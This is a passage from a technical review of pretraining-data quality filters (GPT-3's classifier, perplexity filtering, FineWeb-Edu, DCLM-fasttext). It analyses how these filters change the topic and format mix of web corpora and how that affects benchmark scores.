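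GPT-3's actual sampling was probably stricter than either scenario. *The Pile* (2021) used the same formula with an exponent of 3 and kept 24% of its pages. It calculated that GPT-3's exponent of 9 would have kept 6%. The tilt towards news and research may well have been stronger in GPT-3's training data than under AboutMe's 10% cut, but OpenAI has not released the data needed to check this.

### Blogs and the perplexity filter

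The Gopher rules removed only 19% of pages from personal blogs, one of the lowest rates of any topic, but three of the four classifiers rank blogs among their most removed topics. The classifier that used Reddit links as its reference text placed 18% of blog pages in the top tenth of scores and 16% in the bottom tenth. The cluster covers many subjects, so one blog may review films while another describes a family's weekends. OpenWebText also includes many pages from blogging platforms such as Tumblr and Medium. The classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites removed the most blogs, perhaps because Wikipedia's editors seldom cite them.

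A different way to use Wikipedia as a model of good text is to measure perplexity. Perplexity is a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each word, given the words before it)

*CCNet* (2019) describes a pipeline that trains a small language model on Wikipedia in each of 48 languages and computes the perplexity of every crawled page. Perplexity is lower when the words are easier to predict. If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100. The pipeline then sorts the pages by perplexity into three equal groups, and developers can keep the lowest group or the lowest two.

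Lucy and colleagues found that the perplexity filter's ranking of topics had a correlation of only 0.38 with that of a classifier trained on Wikipedia, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. Its correlation with the ranking from fastText's English test was much higher, at 0.86. When the filter removed the tenth of pages it rated worst, it removed 24% of fashion pages, 23% of online-store pages and 20% of furniture and jewellery pages. Its strict cut kept 24% of legal pages, the highest rate of any topic.

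The formulas suggest why. Perplexity depends only on how predictable a page is to a model of Wikipedia, with no term like P_crawl to account for how common its words are in the crawl. A sentence offering reliable cleaning at fair prices is fairly easy to predict, and its perplexity stays the same however many similar sentences the crawl contains. The classifier gives such a page a lower score because its words are so common in the crawl. The perplexity model also takes word order into account, and a string of product names and sizes is hard to predict. In practice, the perplexity filter therefore penalises pages with little running prose, as the rules and the English test do, while the classifier is more sensitive to subject.

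### Opinion pieces in school newspapers

AboutMe compares whole websites, so its topics differ in format as well as subject. For example, news sites mostly publish articles, while estate agents' sites mostly publish listings. Gururangan and colleagues avoid much of this problem by comparing only articles from American high school newspapers.

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* mainly tested whether the GPT-3 filter scored school newspaper articles differently depending on a school's wealth and location, and found that it did. The study collected 1.95 million articles from school newspapers that used the same website template, then narrowed these to 910,000 articles published by 1,410 high schools between 2010 and 2019. It scored them with a copy of the filter rebuilt from its published description. The copy was trained on 240 million words of reference text, split equally between Wikipedia,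 OpenWebText and a books collection, and 240 million words of Common Crawl. On held-out text, it told reference text from crawl 92% of the time.

An interview with a graduating student scored 0.001, while a report on Nike's advertising campaign with the American football player Colin Kaepernick scored 0.99. School articles also tended to score lower than professional news.

To measure the effect of topic, Gururangan and colleagues took 10,000 opinion pieces and ran a topic model, a program that found ten groups of words that tend to occur together. They then fitted a regression to estimate how much each topic changes the score when length and the use of pronouns stay the same. Food was the baseline, so the table gives differences in percentage points from a piece entirely about food.

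| Most typical words of the topic | Difference from food |
|---|---|
| Trump, president, election | +35 |
| game, team, players | +25 |
| people, women, media | +20 |
| music, album, song | +11 |
| movie, film, movies | +6 |
| school, college, year | −4 |
| christmas, dress, holiday | −6 |

Doubling the length of a piece raised its score by 9 points. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5, which may also explain some of the low scores for blogs in AboutMe.

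The 35-point gap is large, and product pages or missing photographs cannot explain it because every text is an opinion piece. It is the best evidence that the classifier responds to subject itself. But the regression accounts for only a third of the variation in scores, and students may write more formally about elections than about restaurants. Controlling for pronouns and length removes only part of that difference in formality.

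### Factual accuracy, exam marks and literary prizes

If the filter's score depends mostly on the topic term, it should be a poor measure of other kinds of quality. Gururangan and colleagues tested this in three ways.

The classifier's scores for 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable did not differ significantly from its scores for 7,700 articles from outlets rated as unreliable. One article that accused the German government of starving unvaccinated people scored 0.93. Reliable and unreliable outlets cover the same events in much the same vocabulary, and word counts don't show whether a claim is true.

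They next scored 12,100 essays that examiners had marked for the TOEFL, an exam in English as a foreign language. The scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the marks and depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate the merits of products scored 0.74 on average, while essays on whether it is best to travel in a guided group scored 0.05. Together, question and mark explained 71% of the variation in scores, nearly all of it due to the question.

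The high scores for essays on advertising are surprising, since words about products should be typical of the crawl. Gururangan and colleagues note that the travel question prompted essays about personal experiences, which would lower their scores. Another possible cause, which they did not test, is that text extracted from news sites often contains the label "Advertisement" between paragraphs, so a classifier could have learned to treat that word as a sign of news. A topic's average score can depend on a few words whose weights have little to do with the subject.

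The last test used books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, and their scores depended heavily on genre. The winning poetry and plays scored lower than the winning nonfiction and novels, and even lower than amateur fan fiction. Poems and plays have unusual layouts and vocabulary, and the reference text probably contained few of them.

These comparisons show that among competently written texts, a high score is a poor guide to accuracy or skill. OpenAI built the filter to remove low-quality documents from a raw crawl, and it may still be useful for that, since none of the three collections resembles a raw crawl.

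### Use since 2020

For a few years this was the standard type of classifier filter. Nait Saada and colleagues list GPT-3, LLaMA, Google's GLaM and PaLM, and RedPajama among the projects that used it. The choice of reference text had little formal justification. Xie and colleagues, who also used Wikipedia and books as a stand-in for quality, write that doing so "is just a heuristic".

Evidence that the filter helped was also mixed. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) compared models trained on equal amounts of text filtered at different strengths, and very strict filtering made them worse at some tasks. When Xie and colleagues applied GPT-3's method to the Pile, small models trained on the result scored 79.9 on a set of language tests, compared with 80.3 for models trained on a random selection. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the filter, because the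 web text in the Pile had already been through a similar one. Selecting the text the filter scored highest, without GPT-3's random element, raised the models' test score to 81.5.

Open English pipelines changed their approach to filtering with *DataComp-LM* (2024), which compared several kinds of filter on the same web text, including a perplexity filter trained on Wikipedia, books and academic papers. A fastText classifier did best. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) explains that the reference text for the version developers later adopted was a mixture of instructions with answers and popular explanations written by Reddit users. Reddit therefore still shapes the filter, but through its users' own writing instead of the news stories they link to.

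GPT-3-type filters are now mostly out of use for English text. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) scores pages with ten classifiers from recent open projects, none of which is of this type.

Newer English classifiers still give higher scores to text that reads like Wikipedia, even though their developers trained them on ratings of educational value. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale that runs to 5, and the averages from two Nemotron-CC classifiers rose by about 0.4. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of the pages went from a score of 2 or less to passing the usual cutoff of 3. FineWeb-Edu's average rose in all 26 subject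 areas tested.

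## What filters for educational or instructive text keep and drop

Developers used two filters to select much of the open English web text released since 2024. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that resemble school material, and DCLM-fasttext keeps pages that resemble a chatbot's instructions and answers. Both sharply reduce fashion, food, travel and product pages, even in a corpus that has already passed rule-based filters. They also reduce the share of news articles, so the finding that filters retain news applies only to the older classifiers. The two filters differ most in how much entertainment, games and fiction they keep.

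### How the two filters score a page

The name FineWeb-Edu refers to both a corpus and the classifier that selected it. To build the classifier, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's large language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct grade 460,000 FineWeb pages for educational value. They instructed the model to award each page up to five points, one at a time.

| Point | What earns it |
|---|---|
| First | Some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements |
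| Second | Some educational content, though it may be superficial, disorganised or mixed with other material |
| Third | Key concepts from school curricula, presented coherently |
| Fourth | Clear and focused material, like a textbook chapter, at grade-school level or below |
| Fifth | Outstanding material for teaching at primary or grade school |

Penedo and colleagues aimed the instructions at schoolchildren so that the model would not favour highly technical pages, such as abstracts of research papers.

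They then trained a small model on 410,000 of the graded pages to predict the grades, because they had 15 trillion tokens to score. It turns each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the page's content, and computes a grade as a weighted sum of those numbers. The team rounded these predictions to whole numbers and kept pages with a grade of 3 or more. On the other 50,000 graded pages, the small model's decisions had an F1 score of 82% against Llama's. (F1 combines the share of pages kept by the small model that Llama also graded 3 or more with the share of pages Llama graded 3 or more that the small model kept.) The filter kept 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9% of FineWeb.

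The third point probably accounts for most of the filter's effect on topics, because a page usually needs it to be kept and the instructions tie it to school curricula. An article on how flax becomes linen could earn that point, but even a well-written listing for a linen dress would be unlikely to. Unlike GPT-3's filter, FineWeb-Edu's does not compare pages with the crawl, so a subject is not marked down just for being common on the web.

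DCLM-fasttext is closer to the older design. It is a fastText classifier that uses words and word pairs to recognise text like its reference text. According to Wettig and colleagues, that reference text is mostly conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4, and the rest is explanations by Reddit users. The topic term from the GPT-3 filter therefore also applies here, so a subject common in these conversations and explanations can gain share whether or not a school would teach it.

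### How WebOrganizer labels pages

Penedo and colleagues checked their filter for topic effects by sorting 50,000 pages each from FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu into clusters of similar pages. The share of pages on education and teaching was 3.2 percentage points higher in FineWeb-Edu, and the share on history, culture and politics was 2.2 points higher. Business, finance and law lost 3.2 points, food and recipes 2.1, fashion and clothing 1.3, and jewellery and shopping 0.8. These changes are hard to compare without the original shares, because a loss of 1.3 points would nearly eliminate a topic that started at 1.4% but remove only a small part of one that started at 20%.

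The shares before and after filtering come from WebOrganizer, a labelling tool by Wettig and colleagues. The team drew up its 24 topics and 24 formats from existing web directories and refined them by having Llama-3.1-405B label sample pages. To label 200 billion tokens, they trained a 140-million-parameter classifier, first on a million labels from a small Llama model and then on 80,000 from the 405B model.

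Written rules determine how to classify borderline text. Cosmetics count as Fashion and Beauty, while furniture and property listings count as Home and Hobbies. A detailed description of a tourist destination goes under History, which includes geography. A recipe has the topic Food and Dining and the format Tutorial.

The small classifier agreed with Llama-3.1-405B on 93.5% of topic labels and 91.8% of format labels. In the worst categories, agreement was 87.1% for topics and 80.5% for formats. These figures cover only pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, or 86% of pages for topics and 79% for formats. Accuracy is probably lower on the remaining, more ambiguous pages.

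Agreement with another model also does not show that a person would choose the same label. Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025), in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, used the same 24 topics and had one student label 100 Romanian texts. The best language model they tested matched 73% of the student's labels. They did not test Llama-3.1-405B, and models may do better in English, but the 93.5% does not measure accuracy against human labels.

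Labelling errors probably did not cause the largest effects. If random errors put pages from other subjects into the fashion category, those pages would pass the filter at closer to the average rate and pull fashion's amplification factor towards 1. If the measured factor were still far below 1, the real loss would be even larger than the measured one.

### Topics and formats that shrink or grow

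Wettig and colleagues ran each filter on the 200-billion-token corpus and kept the highest-scoring pages until they had 30 billion tokens, or 15% of the text. The table gives the amplification factors for selected topics.

| Topic | Share before filtering | Factor, FineWeb-Edu | Factor, DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 2.3% | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Science and Technology | 4.1% | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Health | 6.5% | 2.2 | 1.2 |
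| Education and Jobs | 5.5% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Politics | 7.9% | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Home and Hobbies | 5.9% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Food and Dining | 3.6% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Travel | 3.3% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sports and Fitness | 7.3% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Games | 3.0% | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Fashion and Beauty | 2.4% | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Multiplying a factor by 15% gives the fraction of a topic's text that the filter kept. FineWeb-Edu kept about 60% of the history text and 2% of the fashion text. DCLM-fasttext kept about 4% of the fashion text.

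The corresponding factors for formats are below.

| Format | Share before filtering | Factor, FineWeb-Edu | Factor, DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge article | 3.6% | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Nonfiction writing | 6.6% | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Tutorial | 3.6% | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Question-and-answer forum | 0.8% | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Personal blog | 22.9% | 0.7 | 1.1 |
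| News article | 9.0% | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Comment section | 8.3% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Product page | 11.5% | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The two filters agree on most subjects connected with shopping and leisure but differ on entertainment, which includes films, music and celebrities. FineWeb-Edu cuts entertainment's share by four fifths, whereas DCLM-fasttext raises it slightly and also favours games, stories and comment sections. This is probably because DCLM-fasttext's reference text includes chatbot requests, and people ask chatbots for stories and game tips. It also includes Reddit explanations, which are forum posts. Neither source has much in common with the school material that FineWeb-Edu favours.

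News articles lose share under both filters. In AboutMe, by contrast, the older type of classifier tripled the share of news sites when Reddit links were the reference text. The two studies define news slightly differently, because AboutMe grouped whole websites, whereas WebOrganizer's news format covers only journalists' reports on current events. WebOrganizer counts editorials, profiles and long reads as nonfiction writing, which gains share under both filters, as does the topic of politics. These filters therefore shift the corpus from daily reports towards essays and background, rather than removing journalism in general.

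FineWeb-Edu must be responding to the subject of fashion, or to how people write about it, as well as to the type of page. If the filter responded only to format, a topic made up entirely of product pages would have a factor of about 0.4. Fashion's factor should be higher than that, because the topic presumably also includes blog posts and tutorials, which survive more often, but it is 0.1. User reviews survive even less often than product pages, but they make up only 1.9% of the corpus. Food's share also falls by more than half, even though recipes count as tutorials, whose share nearly doubles.

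The same test is inconclusive for DCLM-fasttext, whose factors are 0.2 for product pages and 0.3 for fashion. If nearly all fashion text came from product pages, a preference for some formats over others could explain the loss of fashion text.

None of these factors include the earlier losses to rules and deduplication. If the rules removed fashion text at as high a rate as the Gopher rules did in AboutMe, fashion's share of the original crawl was higher than 2.4% and its total loss is larger than the table shows. The published FineWeb-Edu corpus was also filtered more strictly than this reproduction, keeping 9% of its starting text instead of 15%.

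### Topic spread in finished corpora

For CuraWeb, Li and colleagues compared corpora that developers can download. They took 50 million pages from each and sorted them into 26 topics with a single classifier, which they had trained on labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They measured how evenly each corpus spreads over the topics by its entropy:

entropy = −sum of [topic's share × log₂(topic's share)]

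The entropy would be 0 bits if every page had the same topic and 4.70 bits if all 26 topics had equal shares. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives a figure that is easier to interpret, the number of equally common topics that would have the same entropy. The table includes this number and the average score on ten language-model tests. To get the test scores, Li and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens from each filtered corpus.

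| Corpus | Entropy, bits | Equivalent number of equal topics | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.44 | 21.7 | – |
| Nemotron-CC | 4.38 | 20.8 | 45.7% |
| DCLM | 4.31 | 19.8 | 46.3% |
| CuraWeb | 4.30 | 19.6 | 48.1% |
| Dolma 3 (used for Olmo 3) | 4.09 | 17.0 | 45.3% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.73 | 13.3 | 44.3% |

FineWeb-Edu is by far the most concentrated in a few topics. Its three largest topics make up 48.2% of its pages, including science at 19.0% and health at 17.6%, while CuraWeb's three largest make up 26.5%. These figures support the WebOrganizer results, in which FineWeb-Edu's filter raised Science and Technology to 15.8% of the text and Health to 14.3%. The agreement is more convincing because the two studies used different topic lists and samples. They also agree on DCLM, where Li and colleagues found that arts and entertainment was the dominant topic.

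FineWeb-Edu also has a narrower vocabulary. A sample of it contained 3.2 million distinct word sequences, compared with 4.7 million in a DCLM sample of nearly the same length.

A corpus can have high topic entropy and still differ from the web. Swapping the shares of shopping and science would leave the entropy unchanged, so DCLM's entropy can be nearly normal even though its filter removes much of the fashion text. When Li and colleagues divided the 26 topics into 105 finer ones, DCLM's entropy was 6.12 bits and Common Crawl's was 5.92. Every filtered corpus except FineWeb-Edu was spread more evenly across the finer topics than Common Crawl. Filtering can even out a corpus by shrinking categories that dominate the web, but this also changes representation.

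The test scores are weak evidence that a wide spread of topics makes a better model. FineWeb-Edu has both the lowest entropy and the lowest average score, but Nemotron-CC has the highest entropy of the filtered corpora and only the third-best average. More than half of the difference between FineWeb-Edu's average and DCLM's comes from one test, MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 28.0% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the one trained on DCLM scored 39.2%. Without MMLU, FineWeb-Edu would have a higher average than Dolma 3.

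The low MMLU score is also odd for a corpus of educational text. Penedo and colleagues found that training a smaller model on FineWeb-Edu instead of unfiltered FineWeb raised its MMLU score from 33% to 37%. Wettig and colleagues found that the FineWeb-Edu filter did slightly better on MMLU than DCLM-fasttext in their training runs. The corpora in CuraWeb's comparison also differ in more than their topics, including how their text was extracted and deduplicated.

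CuraWeb's pipeline offers a more useful comparison because it grades pages in two ways. After applying the rules, Li and colleagues removed pages that scored badly for writing, coherence, completeness or safety. This removed about a third of the remaining pages. It reduced adult content, online communities and games the most and barely affected clothing. A later sampling step favoured pages with high scores for knowledge, educational value, practical help and reasoning. That step made health the largest topic, at 9.1%, and substantially reduced shopping and property. Many shop pages therefore pass a classifier for writing but lose share when a classifier grades how much they teach.

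### Results in Romanian and Portuguese

If the FineWeb-Edu instructions alone determined which subjects survive, translating them should produce roughly the same pattern in another language. Negoiță and colleagues tried this on the Romanian part of FineWeb2. They translated the instructions, had Google's Gemma-3-12B grade more than a million texts, and trained a small Romanian classifier on the grades. They then kept texts that scored at least 3.5 and compared their topics with those of filtered English text from FineWeb.

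Food and Dining had similar shares of the Romanian and English text before filtering, but filtering raised its share in Romanian and lowered it in English. The filtered Romanian corpus also had more text on finance and business than the English one, and much less on science and mathematics. Differences in the source pages explain part of this, since the Romanian pages contained more on finance before filtering, but they cannot explain the result for food.

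The study does not isolate the cause. Romanian food pages may contain more explanation than English ones, or the Romanian classifier may score recipes higher than the English one does. The language model that supplies the grades could also matter. Negoiță and colleagues gave several models the same 100 texts and compared their grades with a set of reference grades. Gemma-3-12B, with Romanian instructions, had a typical error of 1.0 point. Llama-3-70B, the model behind FineWeb-Edu, had an error of 1.4 points with English instructions and 1.6 with Romanian ones. These errors are large because a one-point difference can decide whether a page is kept. The reference grades are also imperfect because half came from a single annotator and half from the FineWeb-Edu classifier. Running the English and Romanian classifiers on translations of the same recipes would help separate these explanations.

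The Romanian filter also removed most texts at preschool and primary-school level, and texts at higher levels made up a larger share of what remained. This is strange because its instructions called for primary-school material. A possible reason is that pages that teach nothing often use simple language, while pages that introduce concepts tend to be harder to understand.

The evidence for Portuguese concerns how filtering affects a model's abilities. In *Curió-Edu 7B*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) selected pages that scored above 2.5 either for educational value or for science, technology, engineering and mathematics, so the filter favored technical subjects by design. About 10 billion of the corpus's 120 billion tokens passed. The team then continued training Llama 2, an older model that had seen little Portuguese, on either the filtered text or the full corpus.

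The model with 7 billion parameters scored higher when trained on the filtered text, with 37.6 against 34.6 on a broad Portuguese benchmark, even though it trained on only a fifth as many tokens. It also scored higher on questions about Brazil (40.3 against 36.3) and on social media tasks (41.0 against 39.2), where a narrower corpus might have hurt. For a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the filtered text led to a slightly lower overall score, 13.7 against 14.4, and a much lower score on ethics. Almeida and colleagues suggest that small models may suffer more from the loss of variety. None of the benchmark's ten reported categories covers food, clothing or shopping, so the tests could have missed a loss of knowledge about the subjects that the English filters cut most.

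### Stricter filters and deliberate topic choices

Some recent developers apply educational filters more strictly as training goes on. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers scored pages using a method like FineWeb-Edu's and raised the cutoff in later phases, first keeping the top 50% and then the top 35%. They also sampled from groups of pages on science, technical documentation and reasoning. This sampling narrows the range of subjects on purpose, and the stricter cutoff may also narrow it as a side effect.

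*Edu-QuRating* (2026) further filters a version of FineWeb-Edu, an already filtered corpus, with 322 million entries. It scores each entry for factual accuracy, engaging lessons and teaching structure, and keeps those above the median on all three, which leaves 52 million, or 16%. If the three scores were unrelated, 12.5% would have remained, so they overlap only modestly, and each removes many entries that the others would have kept. Fashion and entertainment were already scarce in the corpus before this second selection.

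Topic shares for a finished corpus cannot show what its filters removed. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) reports that its filtered text is 10.2% Home and Hobbies and 10.3% entertainment, with tutorials as the largest format at 15.9%. FineWeb-Edu's topic shares in the WebOrganizer comparison were much lower, at 3.0% for Home and Hobbies and 1.6% for entertainment. But Blu-WERP uses 17 topics instead of 24, and its starting text may have had a different mix of topics. Still, the figures suggest that a heavily filtered corpus can contain plenty of text about everyday life.

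Dolma 3 avoids the side effect by design. Ettinger and colleagues first sort web pages into WebOrganizer's 24 topics, then rank the pages by quality within each topic and divide them into 20 tiers. A fashion page is ranked only against other fashion pages, so low average scores for fashion cannot by themselves shrink the topic. The developers then set each topic's share separately. This method does not guarantee a broad corpus, and Dolma 3's lower entropy shows that its pages are spread less evenly across topics than DCLM's. In the CuraWeb comparison, computers and electronics, together with arts and entertainment, made up 26.4% of Dolma 3's pages. The narrower spread probably reflects the mixture the developers chose and the sources they added to the web pages.

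## Whether quality can be separated from topic

Filters that reduce the share of text about fashion, food and travel also tend to produce models with better test scores. The scores could improve because badly written pages are gone or because science has replaced fashion. Developers could keep the first kind of improvement without losing topics by filtering each topic separately, but they would have to give up some of the second kind to keep the topics. Experiments on models with about 1 billion parameters suggest that both contribute. Copying FineWeb-Edu's mix of topics and formats reproduces most of its gain, but choosing better pages within a fixed mix adds more. Which topics are worth cutting also depends on the test used.

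### The case for filtering

Few developers have enough computing power to train on everything they collect, so each page they keep takes the place of another. A defender of filtering can therefore accept that fashion loses more pages than law, on the grounds that a model learns less from many fashion pages for the same amount of computation. In AboutMe, fashion pages were often very short or repetitive. Many longer fashion pages are promotional and resemble thousands of others. After ten thousand listings for linen dresses, a model probably learns very little from one more.

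Models do perform better when trained on filtered text. Wettig and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on nine tests. The average was 51.6 with a random sample of the corpus, 54.2 with text selected by FineWeb-Edu and 55.1 with text selected by DCLM-fasttext. *TBDFiltering* (2026) similarly reports that Google's Gemma 3 models, trained from scratch on 172 billion tokens from three public web datasets, scored significantly better on eight tests with text chosen by the paper's own filter than with a random sample. That filter uses FineWeb-Edu's grading instructions, so its gain also comes from selecting educational text.

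The argument depends on limited computing power. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested what happens without that limit. They made five filtered versions of a random 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, keeping between 2% and 50% of the text. They trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text many times, and measured how well the models predicted text from three other collections. Two of these were educational: FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a set of AI-written texts.

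The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, never performed as well when trained on the unfiltered text as when trained on four of the five filtered versions. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually performed better with the unfiltered text than with any of the five. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can learn from poor text without losing what it has learned from good text, while a small one lacks the capacity. Even adding pages with their words in random order improved the larger models, perhaps because these pages still show which words occur together.

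As the crawl grows, a model trained on unfiltered text needs far more computation to catch up with one trained on filtered text. With 1 billion parameters, the unfiltered model overtook one trained on rule-filtered text after about one pass over 670 million tokens, but needed about ten passes over a sample of 10 billion. Extrapolating to 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training without filtering becomes the best choice at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs so far, and they expect filtering to remain important while computation is scarce.

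The extrapolation is long, but the small-scale result suggests that the removed pages have some value. Filtering looks more like a way to save computation than a way to remove worthless pages. That saving is useful, but it does not show that fashion pages are the right ones to drop.

### Imitating a filter

A quality filter changes how much text each topic and format contributes to a corpus, and it also selects particular pages within each of them. Wettig and colleagues separated these two effects by reproducing each filter's mix of topics and formats without using its scores for individual pages.

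In one experiment, researchers measured each topic's share of the text that FineWeb-Edu's filter kept, then drew random pages from the unfiltered corpus in the same proportions. The resulting sample has the same share of science as the filtered text, but its science pages were not selected for quality, so some are badly written. If a model trained on this sample scores as well as one trained on the filtered text, the filter's choice of pages within each topic did not improve the score.

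Wettig and colleagues repeated this with format shares, with topic and format shares together, and with DCLM-fasttext. The table's last column gives each model's perplexity on held-out text from the unfiltered corpus. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

| Training text | Average of nine tests | Part of the filter's gain | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the corpus | 51.6 | – | 30.3 | 12.1 |
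| FineWeb-Edu's selection | 54.2 | 100% | 34.3 | 14.7 |
| Its topic shares only | 52.4 | 29% | 32.5 | 12.6 |
| Its format shares only | 52.5 | 33% | 32.8 | 12.3 |
| Its topic and format shares | 53.8 | 84% | 33.2 | 12.9 |
| DCLM-fasttext's selection | 55.1 | 100% | 33.4 | 14.0 |
| Its topic shares only | 51.8 | 9% | 31.5 | 12.2 |
| Its format shares only | 52.0 | 16% | 31.4 | 12.2 |
| Its topic and format shares | 52.8 | 35% | 32.0 | 12.5 |

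Changes in the mix of topics and formats account for 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain but only 35% of DCLM-fasttext's. Most of DCLM-fasttext's gain therefore comes from which pages it selects within each topic and format. A developer could in principle keep that benefit while restoring the topics the filter reduces.

These percentages are imprecise. The 9% of DCLM-fasttext's gain that topic shares alone recover corresponds to a difference of about 0.2 or 0.3 points, which could easily be noise. On MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, topic shares alone recover more, 55% of FineWeb-Edu's gain and 41% of DCLM-fasttext's.

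Even the 84% does not show that dropping fashion improves a model, because the imitation changes the shares of all topics and formats at once. The gain could come mainly from adding science and academic writing. Cuts to fashion, food and travel make only a small part of the room for that added text. Together the three topics fall from 9.3% of the text to 3.0%, which frees 6.3% of the corpus, while entertainment and sports free nearly twice as much. One more training run of the imitation, with fashion, food and travel kept at their original shares, would show what their loss contributes.

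Filtering with FineWeb-Edu raises perplexity on ordinary web text from 12.1 to 14.7, while copying only its topic and format shares raises it to 12.9. Copying the shares therefore gives 84% of the test gain with about a third of the increase in perplexity. The rest of the increase comes from the filter's choice of pages within each topic and format, so FineWeb-Edu also narrows the text on the subjects it keeps.

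### How the best mixture depends on the test

If some topics simply contained better text, the same training mixture should suit different tests. Wettig and colleagues checked this by tuning the topic and format shares for MMLU and HellaSwag, separately and together. In HellaSwag, a model must choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

To find the mixtures, the researchers trained 512 small models, each on 1 billion tokens from a different random mixture. They measured how much probability each model gave to the correct answers, then fitted a regression that predicts that probability from the share of each topic or format in the mixture. They then searched for the mixture with the highest predicted probability, allowing no topic or format to grow more than 6.5-fold. On 50 mixtures not used to fit the regression, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of about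 0.9.

| Topic or format | Share of corpus | Tuned for MMLU | Tuned for HellaSwag | Tuned for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and Technology | 4.1% | 26.3% | 2.3% | 25.5% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.0% | 5.1% | 7.1% |
| History | 2.3% | 6.7% | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| Home and Hobbies | 5.9% | 1.1% | 16.5% | 10.9% |
| Sports and Fitness | 7.3% | 0.1% | 12.3% | 4.5% |
| Fashion and Beauty | 2.4% | 0.0% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
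| Food and Dining | 3.6% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| Travel | 3.3% | 3.4% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| *Academic writing* | 2.7% | 16.8% | 1.9% | 16.9% |
| *Tutorial* | 3.6% | 5.3% | 20.2% | 20.3% |
| *Product page* | 11.5% | 6.0% | 7.6% | 5.3% |

The mixture for MMLU contains no fashion text, while the one for HellaSwag doubles the share of fashion and nearly triples that of Home and Hobbies. Science rises more than sixfold for MMLU and falls by almost half for HellaSwag. Many HellaSwag passages come from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles that WebOrganizer counts as tutorials, which likely explains the amount of tutorial text in the HellaSwag mixture.

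Fashion pages can get a share of zero even if they do not damage a model's exam knowledge. The shares must add up to 100%, so if a page of science helps slightly more than a page of fashion, the search will keep replacing fashion with science until it reaches a limit. The small shares are also uncertain, and Wettig and colleagues warn that the predictions are sensitive to noise and may not carry over to larger models.

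The two tests do agree about product pages, which shrink in all three mixtures. This supports the defence of filtering, at least for these pages. But fashion doubles in the HellaSwag mixture, so other kinds of writing about clothes may be useful for everyday common sense.

Wettig and colleagues then trained full-sized models on random pages drawn in the tuned topic and format shares.

| Mixture | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of nine tests |
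|---|---|---|---|
| Original shares | 30.3 | 57.5 | 51.6 |
| Tuned for MMLU | 33.2 | 54.1 | 53.0 |
| Tuned for HellaSwag | 30.2 | 61.4 | 53.9 |
| Tuned for both | 32.7 | 60.1 | 54.6 |

Each mixture tuned for one test raises the score on that test and leaves the other score unchanged or lower. The mixture tuned for both tests gets most of the improvement on each. Without using page quality scores, it reaches an average slightly higher than FineWeb-Edu's 54.2.

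FineWeb-Edu's own results follow the same pattern as those of the MMLU mixture. It scores 56.0 on HellaSwag, below the random sample's 57.5. Four of the nine tests mainly cover science or academic knowledge, and on these FineWeb-Edu beats the random sample by an average of 6.6 points. On the other five, which mostly test everyday common sense, it averages about half a point less than the random sample. Its whole advantage therefore comes from tests close to the school material it was built to find. DCLM-fasttext beats the random sample on both groups, by an average of 5.7 points on the first and 1.7 on the second.

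A developer who judged filters only on the five common-sense tests would have little reason to choose FineWeb-Edu. "Quality" in this sense depends partly on which tests developers use. None of the nine tests was designed to measure knowledge of clothing, restaurants or travel.

### Filtering within fixed shares

To test quality and topic separately, Wettig and colleagues also applied the filters within the tuned mixture. The mixture determined how many tokens to take from each combination of topic and format, and they took the highest-scoring pages from each. The score a page needed therefore varied between combinations, and a fashion tutorial was ranked only against other fashion tutorials. The table gives the average of the nine tests.

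| How pages were chosen | Shares not controlled | Shares tuned for both tests |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 51.6 | 54.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 54.2 | 56.2 |
| DCLM-fasttext | 55.1 | 56.1 |

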